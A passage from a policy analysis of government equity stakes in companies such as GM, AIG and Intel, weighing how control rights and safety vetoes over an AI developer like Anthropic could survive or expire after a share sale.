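The government lost less on Chrysler than on General Motors, partly because it had put in less. Fiat did not pay cash for its shares. A partner that did might have reduced the loss further, but none was available.

Intel's paper gain is the least informative of the four results. At the record closing price in June 2026, the government's shares were worth about $41 billion, a gain of $35 billion. By November 6, they had lost about $25 billion of that value. The stake was supposed to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States, and neither share price shows whether Intel will finish its Ohio factories.

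It is also unclear how much the government paid for the Intel shares, since it had already promised Intel the money as grants. In return for the shares, it gave up conditions on those grants, which are hard to value.

### Which control rights survive a sale

When the government sells its shares, the buyer normally gets the votes but often not the government's special rights. If Commerce sold its Intel shares, the board would lose a guaranteed supporter, because an ordinary investor could vote against the board. The Treasury's right to detailed reports from GM lasted only while it owned at least 10 percent of the company. At AIG, the New York Fed's right to approve major decisions ended when the company repaid the loan, four months before the Treasury sold any shares.

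Anthropic's Class N stock generally gains voting rights when its holder sells it to an outside buyer. Selling the stake to one large investor could therefore give that investor more influence than the government ever had, so the agreement should require sales to many buyers.

The government can keep control after selling its stake only if that control rests on something other than the shares it sells. One way is to keep a golden share, as Britain did at BAE. Another is to put conditions in the law that authorizes the sale, which bind the company regardless of who buys the shares. When Congress privatized the freight railroad Conrail in the 1980s, it included rail service obligations, ownership limits and rules for the board alongside the terms of the public offering, as the U.S. Code's *Title 45* (1994) records.

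### A time limit for an AI stake

Kahan and Rock examined nonvoting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies, and found that none gave other shareholders strong protection from political interference. They concluded that the government should either develop better structures or sell quickly. Selling quickly makes sense after a rescue, because the reason for owning the company disappears when it recovers. The reason for holding safety vetoes at an AI developer may persist, because the danger they address may grow as models improve.

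| When the government's rights end | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | The company can wait, and buyers know the government has to sell |
| When it has recovered its money | Protects taxpayers | Irrelevant to safety, and meaningless if the shares were a gift |
| When a stated condition is met | Matches the purpose of the stake | Someone has to decide whether the condition has been met |
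| Unless Congress renews them | Forces a public review | Rights can lapse because Congress is deadlocked |
| Never | Suits a fund that pays dividends | The conflicts of interest never end |

The shares and the vetoes should have separate time limits. A fund could keep nonvoting shares indefinitely if its purpose is to pay dividends. The vetoes could end when a licensing law covering every frontier developer takes effect. Until then, Congress could vote every five years on whether to keep them. If Congress failed to vote, the vetoes should continue for a short fixed period so that a deadlock would not end them immediately.

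A time limit also has to allow for how much stock investors can buy. Five percent of Anthropic was worth $87.5 billion at its first-day closing price. The company's public offering raised $93.5 billion, so investors could probably buy a stake of that size, though perhaps at a discount. A government that owned half of Anthropic, worth about $875 billion at that price, could not sell quickly, because it would need more than nine sales as large as the biggest public offering on record.
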